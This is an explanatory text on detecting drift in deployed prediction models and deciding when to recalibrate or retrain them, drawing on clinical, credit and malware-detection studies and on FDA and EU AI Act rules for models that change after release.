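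A change in who receives predictions can look like a decline in the model's performance. In a 2022 commentary, Davis and colleagues described this happening with a model that predicts suicidal thoughts and attempts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. During the model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number rose to 136 because the medical center had begun applying the model to a much broader population. Among the kinds of patients originally included, it was 22, close to the first-year figure.

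### Outcomes that arrive late or change

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%. The bank has to wait 12 months to see whether about five of them default. If it makes 500 loans a month, it needs three months of lending to reach 1,470 cases and another year to learn the last outcomes. It would detect a rise in error from 10% to 12% about 15 months after it began.

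Treatment can also distort the outcomes, as in the earlier hospital examples. When staff save patients whom a model has flagged, those alerts look false in the records. A monitor could therefore report a drop in accuracy because the alerts are working, and the model would appear to improve if staff began to ignore them.

I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with intensive-care data in which using models to predict kidney injury and death could impair the performance of existing models. Such changes can be hard to interpret. In the last year of Davis and colleagues' evaluation of a readmission model at Vanderbilt, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions may have started to fall, which could mean that care had improved or that the model's calibration had worsened.

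A partial remedy is to monitor the patients whom the model did not flag, because no alert affected their care. This can reveal missed cases, but not a rise in false alarms.

### ADWIN: a window that adjusts its own length

A monitor that averages recent errors needs a window length, and choosing one involves the same trade-off as choosing a training window. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) proposed ADWIN, which chooses the length from the data. After each new outcome, ADWIN tries different ways to split the window into an older and a newer part. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it reports drift and discards the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

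The basic threshold is

√(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of cases in the two parts, n is their sum, and δ controls how readily the method raises false alarms. Take a window of 2,000 cases with a 10% error rate, after which the rate jumps to 20%. With δ = 0.05, the threshold falls below the 10-point difference after about 900 new cases. The single test above needed about 70. The extra cases are the price of checking after every outcome and at every possible cut. Versions that allow for the variance of the errors react sooner.

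According to *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023), ADWIN works with any numerical series, so a team can apply it to squared errors or to the model's uncertainty. In the study of veterans' surgery, Davis and colleagues applied a one-sided version to calibration errors so that improvements did not trigger updates. A related method, KSWIN, compares the whole distribution of errors in an older window with that in a newer one. It raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two distributions passes a threshold, according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), so it can detect a growing spread of errors even when the average is steady.

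These methods detect any change that is too large to be chance. With enough data, that includes changes too small to matter.

### Alarms only for harmful changes

A team that runs a new test every month, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. The same problem arises when a team recalculates one test as data accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary confidence limit designed for a 10% false-alarm rate. The rate stayed within 10% when they checked the limit once, but soon exceeded it when they checked repeatedly. Dividing the permitted 10% among all the checks solves the problem but makes each check much less sensitive.

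Their own method has three steps:

1. Before release, use held-out data to calculate an upper limit on the model's normal error rate.
2. After each new outcome, calculate a lower limit on the average error rate since release.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

The second step uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. The chance of ever raising a false alarm therefore stays below a set level, such as 5%, however often the team checks. The guarantee holds even if the data keep shifting, but it requires true outcomes, independent cases and an error measure with a known maximum.

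In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the upper limit from 1,000 held-out cases was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With that margin, if the measured rate is 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm sounds only when the lower limit passes 17.5%. The tolerance is meant to prevent alarms over small increases, so a rise from 10% to 12% should almost never trigger one.

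Averaging errors since release can delay the alarm. If a model has an error rate of 10% for its first 1,000 cases and 20% after that, its average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method, whose expected delay is shorter for larger rises in error.

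More recent tests track the current error rate directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites one by Timans and colleagues from 2025. Zhang and Cai's method still tracks the average error rate since release, because it is meant to detect lasting declines, but it needs fewer true outcomes. The part on estimating accuracy below explains how.

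### The population stability index

Banks can't wait a year for every warning, so they also check whether their customers still resemble those in the training data. The usual measure is the *population stability index*. An analyst divides an input, or the model's score, into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin now (p) with the share in the snapshot (q):

PSI = the sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

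If two bins each held 50% of customers and now hold 60% and 40%, the index is

0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04

By convention, a population stability index below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the model needs to be rebuilt. If the data was originally split evenly between two bins, the index reaches 0.10 when the split shifts to about 66/34 and 0.25 when it shifts to about 74/26.

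*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis, which did not connect them to sample size or to any defined amount of harm. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) likewise notes that people use them without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss changes. Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often an index with ten equal bins would reach 0.25. The last column shows the results for a real shift, for which the index would be 0.10 with unlimited data.

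| Customers in the sample | No shift | Real shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

The false alarms occur because chance alone makes the index positive. When there is no shift, the index averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of customers. With ten bins and 50 customers, that is 9/50 = 0.18, which is above the first threshold.

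Potgieter and colleagues treat the low figures in the last column as a failure to detect the shift. That criticism is weaker, because a shift that gives an index of 0.10 isn't meant to exceed the 0.25 threshold. Whether the bank should rebuild its model depends on how much the shift harms the predictions, which the index doesn't measure. The researchers propose a statistic based on the chi-square test, which raises an alarm only if there is good evidence that some bin's share has moved by more than a chosen amount, such as 5 percentage points. Its threshold adjusts to the sample size and number of bins, but someone still has to decide how large a shift is tolerable.

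### What inputs can and cannot show

Input monitoring is best at finding broken or altered records. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when the data management software changed. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently, and an adjustment to the inputs let the model work with both systems. A team can detect such a change within days, without waiting for outcomes.

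No input monitor can detect a changed relation if the inputs stay the same. In the first section's example, half the children faced a long queue both before and after the hospital added doctors. The model's accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, but the population stability index for queue length would be zero. If the distribution of the inputs hasn't changed, any statistic calculated only from them is as likely to raise an alarm as it was before the relation changed. Monitoring the model's predictions doesn't help either, because a frozen model calculates them from those inputs.

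Input monitors also commonly make the opposite error, raising an alarm when a change does little harm to the model's accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network that reads handwritten digits on images they had altered in several ways, and tolerated a rise in its error rate of up to 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways was consistently harmful, although it was arguably the mildest change to a human eye. In a second test, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. An input monitor could have raised an alarm in all of these cases.

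Monitoring many inputs increases the number of false alarms. A team that tests 100 stable inputs at the 5% level every month can expect five false alarms a month. Monitoring only the average prediction avoids this problem but can hide real changes. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, one shift may raise customers' predicted risk while another lowers it, leaving the average unchanged.

A backtest can show which inputs deserve attention. For each past month, the team records how much each input shifted and how large the model's error was. If shifts in an input never coincided with larger errors, an alarm about that input probably isn't urgent.

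### Monitoring feature importance

The meaning of a change in feature importance depends on how the team measures importance. Measures such as SHAP values depend only on the model and its inputs, so for a frozen model they also can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. They can even fail to detect a change in the inputs, as with the loan model whose importance ranking barely changed while its inputs drifted.

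*Permutation importance* shuffles one input among the cases and measures how much the model's error increases. If the queue no longer affects waits, shuffling it will no longer make the forecasts worse. This can show which relation has changed, but only after the outcomes arrive, because they are needed to measure the error.

Another option is to refit a simple model every month, purely for monitoring, and compare its weights with earlier ones. The weights will also vary by chance. In the earlier example with 200 cases and uncorrelated inputs, each weight had a standard error of 0.07. The difference between weights from two separate periods has a standard error √2 times as large, so a weight has to move by about 0.19 before the change is significant at the 5% level. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.95, it has to move by 0.64.

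There is little evidence that monitoring variable importance gives useful warnings. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study of heart surgery in the UK from 2012 to 2019 that attributed declining model performance partly to changes in variable importance. This explanation came after the event, so it does not show that tracking importance would have revealed the decline sooner than counting errors.

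### Estimating accuracy with few or no outcomes

If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, its average confidence gives an estimate of its accuracy before the outcomes are known. For example, a model that gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 60% should be right 75% of the time. If harder cases become more common and the share of answers with 60% confidence rises to 80%, the estimate falls to 66%.

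This works under covariate shift, as long as the probabilities stay accurate for each kind of case, but it fails under concept drift. In the waiting-time example, the model was 80% confident in every answer, so its estimated accuracy would stay at 80% after its real accuracy fell to 60%. Zhang and colleagues note that label-free sequential tests can guarantee a low rate of false alarms only under such assumptions about calibration, which are difficult to check.

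Their own method combines a few true outcomes with many substitute labels from another model. In its simplest form, the estimated error is

error against substitute labels on unlabelled cases + (true error − error against substitute labels) on labelled cases

For example, if the substitute labels give an error rate of 8% on the unlabelled cases, and 9% on the labelled cases where the true rate is 12%, they underestimate the error by 3 points. Adding those 3 points to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 11%. The correction removes the bias on average even if the substitute labels are poor, although poor labels save less time. Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in a sequential test like Podkopaev and Ramdas's.

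One study compared three monitors on an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the pictures. Each step included one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The study's own method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A label-free method published by Schirmer and colleagues in 2025 raised no alarm during the experiment.

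The results were similar for a language model that answered questions. Its average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Better substitute labels gave a useful but modest gain, moving the average alarm from step 509 with labels from a small open model to step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a team that wanted a lower chance would have to wait longer for an alarm.

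### A sepsis alert in the spring of 2020

The best-known case of a hospital switching off a model because of a shift occurred at the University of Michigan. The hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 100. Its alert threshold was 6, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported getting too many.

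*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The table shows combined daily figures for all 24 hospitals, with weeks counted from the hospitals' first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
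| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and day 21, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The 43% is the total for all 24 hospitals, though later accounts sometimes link it to the hospital that disabled its model. Michigan is the only hospital that Wong and colleagues report as having paused the alerts.

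The choice of measure would have affected how soon a monitor gave warning. By day 14, the number of alerts was only 9% above its earlier level, but the share of patients with an alert had risen by more than half. The usual thresholds for the population stability index would have helped little. With two bins, for patients with and without an alert, the index was about 0.10 on day 21, barely enough to call for an investigation.

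Part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts was harmless, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and many low-risk patients were absent. But if the only change had been that patients without alerts stayed away, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have made the share 14%, not 21%. The remaining patients must have been sicker, the model must have raised more false alarms, or both.

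The sources differ on which it was. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Wong and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the letter, are more cautious. They did not evaluate the model's accuracy, and they point out that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. Alert counts don't show whether the alerts were correct, so settling the question would require comparing the share of flagged patients who had sepsis before the pandemic with the share after it began.

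At Michigan, nurses gave the warning that led to action. Davis and colleagues likewise observe in their commentary that users may notice a failing model before a performance monitor detects the problem. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make it easy for staff to report such concerns, acknowledge each report, and tell staff what happened as a result.

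## When should a model be retrained, recalibrated or left alone?

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not which repair will help. If only the records have changed, correcting the inputs may be enough. Otherwise, the team has five options, from keeping the model to designing a new one. A larger change can fix more kinds of problem, but it needs more data and alters more of the answers people rely on.

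### From no change to a new design

The smaller corrections are simplest on the log-odds scale. If a model predicts a probability p, its log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has −1.39 and 80% has 1.39.

| Option | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | Problem it can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | L | none | none |
| Shift the intercept | L + a | 1 | predictions too high or too low overall |
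| Rescale the predictions | a + b × L | 2 | predictions also too extreme or too cautious |
| Refit | new weights for the same inputs | one per input, plus a constant | changed relation between inputs and outcome |
| Redesign | new inputs or a new type of model | usually the most | missing or obsolete inputs |

Shifting and rescaling are forms of *recalibration*, which adjusts the predicted probabilities but not the way the model combines its inputs.

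Suppose a disease becomes half as common, falling from 10% to 5% of patients, while its symptoms stay the same. This is label shift, and the correct intercept shift is

a = ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.94 + 2.20 ≈ −0.75

A prediction of 20% then has log-odds of −1.39 − 0.75 = −2.14, which is a probability of about 11%. A prediction of 80% becomes about 65%. Halving the predictions would have given 10%, which is nearly right, and 40%, which is too low because a patient with strong signs of the disease probably still has it.

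Rescaling helps when a model has overfitted its training data and its predictions are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a prediction of 80% becomes 67% and one of 20% becomes 33%.

The British heart-risk model QRISK has gone through the larger kinds of update. According to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, its developers update it every year with recent data and added new inputs when they revised QRISK2 into QRISK3.

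### Why recalibration can't repair a wrong ranking

As long as b is positive, both recalibration formulas keep the cases in the same order of predicted risk, so the AUC stays the same.

Suppose a model gives patients who live alone a 30% risk of readmission and all others 20%. The hospital then starts home visits for patients who live alone, and the true risks become 10% and 25%. Recalibrating the model with an increasing function can't rank the patients who live alone below the others. At best, it gives everybody the same risk, 17.5% if the groups are equal in size. That is correct on average but useless for deciding whom to help. Refitting the model could recover both true risks.

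Comparing the old model with a newly trained one on the same cases can help in choosing between recalibration and retraining. If their AUCs are similar but the old model's probabilities are wrong, recalibration may be enough. Guan and colleagues' review of medical AI describes seven models of acute kidney injury that kept ranking patients about equally well over nine years while their calibration worsened. If the new model has a clearly higher AUC, recalibrating the old one won't make up the difference.

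A team could also recalibrate the model separately for each group of patients, which can change how patients from different groups rank against each other. This requires enough data on every group, but it avoids a problem in the study of veterans' surgery, where one correction for everybody helped men more than women.

### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

A refitted model almost always matches the cases used to fit it better than the old model does, even if nothing has changed, because it has more numbers to adjust. A statistical test can allow for this advantage. Vergouwe et al. (2017) proposed a *closed testing procedure*, which works as follows:

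1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If it doesn't fit the recent cases significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the original after an intercept shift. If it isn't significantly better, use the intercept shift.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the rescaled original. If it isn't significantly better, use the rescaled version. If it is, use the refitted model.

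In one of the paper's examples, the refitted model was significantly better than the original but had overfitted. Its calibration slope, the value of b that would correct its predictions, was 0.86 instead of the ideal 1. The procedure selected the intercept shift, which did not overfit.

In 2019, Davis and colleagues published a test that also works for models such as random forests, which have no fixed list of weights. It balances the accuracy of each possible update against its simplicity, and allows for the uncertainty that comes from having few recent cases. In simulations, its usual recommendation depended on what had changed:

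| Change | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | no update |
| Mix of patients | no update or modest recalibration |
| Outcome rate | intercept shift |
| Relation between inputs and outcome | refitting |

The updates the procedure recommended were calibrated at least about as well as more complex ones. But in tests on two models for veterans' hospitals, it sometimes recommended a simpler update than later results supported, because there were too few recent cases to show that a more complex one was needed.

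In their 2022 commentary, Davis and colleagues point out that such tests assess statistical significance, not whether a difference matters to patients. A large hospital could therefore get a recommendation to refit a model for a trivial gain. The tests also don't show whether the best available update makes the model good enough to use.

### When refitting does worse than recalibration

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) shows what happens when an update has too little data. Its models predicted death within a year of a lung transplant in the United States. The first model was fitted to 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died. The researchers then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, using only that quarter's patients, and tested each update on the next quarter's patients. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths.

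| Quarterly update | Numbers estimated each time | AUC | Calibration slope (ideal: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | 1 | 0.605 | 0.758 |
| Shift and rescale | 2 | 0.601 | 0.771 |
| Closed testing procedure | 0 to 15 | 0.575 | 0.118 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.570 | 0.021 |

The data contained only about four deaths for each number that refitting estimated. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine, a measure of kidney function, so the data from those quarters contained no information about that input's weight. A calibration slope of 0.021 means the differences between patients' predicted risks were almost entirely noise.

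When updates were two years apart instead of quarterly, each used eight times as much new data, and the strategies no longer differed significantly. Adding old data to each quarterly update also helped refitting, but refitting never performed better than recalibration. A hospital with few outcomes should therefore be more willing to recalibrate than to refit.

The study probably overstates the benefit of frequent updates. It updated the model with one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but a real hospital would have to wait a year to learn who survived.

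### How often to retrain

A fixed schedule needs no drift alarm, and a simple calculation can suggest its length. Suppose retraining costs R, and each month of a model's age adds c to the monthly cost of its errors. Over an interval of T months, the average monthly cost is

R/T + c × T/2

which is lowest when T = √(2R/c). If retraining costs $20,000 and each month of age adds $1,000 a month, the best interval is √40, or about six months. Halving the cost of retraining would shorten it only to four and a half months.

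This calculation assumes that models decline steadily, but several of the models discussed earlier failed suddenly. An alarm can trigger an earlier update after a sudden failure and avoid unnecessary updates while performance is stable, although it takes time to detect the change. Tanner et al. (2024) compared the two approaches over ten years with a model of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis. One approach considered an update whenever new data arrived, and the other only when the current model had declined or needed a new structure. Both produced better calibration and ranking than never updating.

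Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, measured the trade-off between cost and stability. They used 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018, trained an XGBoost model on the pre-2010 loans, and tested four policies on each later year. They set the cost of recalibrating at 1 and of retraining at 5. They defined *volatility* as the average absolute change in AUC from one year to the next, plus the same average for calibration error.

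| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered policy left the model alone when the inputs had barely shifted, recalibrated it after a moderate shift if calibration was poor, and retrained it after a large shift. It achieved about 62% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining, at 27% of the cost. The published cost is 12, but one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7 at the stated prices. The initial training may account for the other 5.

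Yearly recalibration made the model better calibrated on average but less steady. Rahman and Tabassum used isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve to the previous year's outcomes, and they suggest that this method was too sensitive to short-term noise. An intercept shift, which estimates only one number, might have been steadier, but they didn't test one.

The result is weak evidence for triggered updates. Rahman and Tabassum chose the triggers on the same years they used to score the policy, and the confidence intervals for volatility overlap. They also didn't test a schedule with equally few updates, such as retraining every four years, so the benefit may come from retraining less often rather than from the triggers. Volatility is a questionable goal, because improvements raise it and a model that is equally bad every year has none. When Rahman and Tabassum counted only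 deteriorations, yearly retraining did best.

*Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* tested triggered retraining on the faster-changing task of identifying more than a hundred kinds of encrypted internet traffic over one year. The alarm measured how far each feature's distribution had shifted and gave more weight to the features that mattered most to the model. After each alarm, the program replaced the oldest training data with new data and retrained the model. The average F1 score was 0.86 with 33 retrainings and 0.55 with none. Much of the drop in the score without retraining came in March, when a change in the network's monitoring equipment affected most kinds of traffic.

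Weighting the features by importance made little difference, since an unweighted alarm led to 28 retrainings and almost the same score. Both alarms relied on the inputs, and the F1 score sometimes fell for weeks without triggering either.

The paper's warning about unstable features is plausible, but it rests on a citation rather than an experiment. The researchers also didn't test a fixed retraining schedule for comparison. The 33 retrainings averaged one every 11 days, so a fixed schedule with that interval would have required about as much retraining.

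Retraining can also harm a model that has influenced its own training data. HealthDay (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions. After one retraining, a model that predicted mortality lost 9 to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. No updating method worked in every scenario.

### Updating with few labels

In some fields, obtaining the true outcomes costs more than retraining. For example, experts may have to inspect a program by hand to decide whether it is malicious. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to reduce this work. *Active learning* selects a few new files for experts to label. *Pseudo-labelling* uses the detector's own predictions as labels for the files it is most confident about.

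They tested both on 137,500 Android apps, retraining every quarter, and on 1.5 million Windows files, retraining every month. The table shows the percentage of malware that a random forest caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files.

| Labels used for each update | Android | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| None (no retraining) | 71.9 | 56.6 |
| Experts label 1%, chosen at random | 71.6 | 67.0 |
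| Experts label 10%, chosen at random | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| Experts label 10%, chosen by BADGE | 80.6 | 84.8 |
| Experts label everything | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Detector labels its most confident 10% | 71.8 | 52.1 |
| Detector labels its most confident 80% | 67.9 | 48.1 |

BADGE picks files that the detector classifies with low confidence and that differ from one another. Labelling the tenth of files it picked gave most of the benefit of labelling them all. A linear detector for Android scored slightly higher with BADGE's 10% (83.5) than with all the labels (82.2). This reduces labelling only for the updates, because experts had already labelled the whole initial training set. With only 1% of the labels, some selection methods left the detector worse than no retraining.

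Pseudo-labels alone also did worse than leaving the detector unchanged. A detector that no longer recognises new malware will confidently label some of it harmless, and its next version then learns from those wrong labels, which is the data feedback described earlier.

Combining the two methods helped when experts could label only 1 or 2% of files. The experts' labels corrected the detector, which then labelled some of the remaining files. But Minnei and colleagues show only the best combination for each dataset, chosen by its score on the test files, which probably exaggerates the gain. The paper also gives 2017 to 2021 as the training period for the Android data but starts testing in January 2020, so either a date is wrong or the early tests contain time leakage.

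### Approving an update

Before an update replaces the old version, the team should test both on the same recent cases. As in a backtest, these cases must come from after the new version's cutoff.

Suppose the old version gets 200 of 2,000 cases wrong. The new version corrects 70 of those errors but makes 50 new ones, so its error rate is 9% instead of 10%. Only the 120 cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. The standard error of the difference is about √120/2,000, or 0.55 percentage points. Testing each version on a separate sample of 2,000 cases would have raised the standard error to 0.93 points. Even with the paired test, the one-point difference is not quite significant at the 5% level.

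The new version should also meet the limits set for the first release, including those for each group's error rates and for churn.

The next step is to run the new version on live data without acting on its outputs. This can reveal faults that a test on stored records would miss. Davis and colleagues warn that some inputs arrive later in live use than in research data, or reach the model in a different form. Comparing the two versions on live data can still unfairly favour the new one, because when the old version's alerts lead to successful treatment, those alerts look false.

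The team should also keep the old version ready to run, along with its thresholds and the code that prepares its inputs, and decide in advance what results would make it switch back. Even with the previous version available, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore it after the GPT-4o update of April 2025. If the old version had already become inaccurate, pausing the model may be safer than switching back to it.

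Davis and colleagues note that the licence for a commercial model may forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain it. They also recommend telling users about every update. The American College of Surgeons does this with a banner on its surgical risk calculator, to prepare users for changed predictions and ask them to report concerns.

### Rules for models that change after release

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve updates in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them,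 and an assessment of their impact.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one. Some other changes still require an application. For example, a plan for a sepsis alert might cover yearly recalibration within stated limits but not adding a new input. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not legally enforceable.

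Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written monitoring plan. Article 43 requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial, which resembles the American approach.

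These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit assessment and employment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices apply from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing association.
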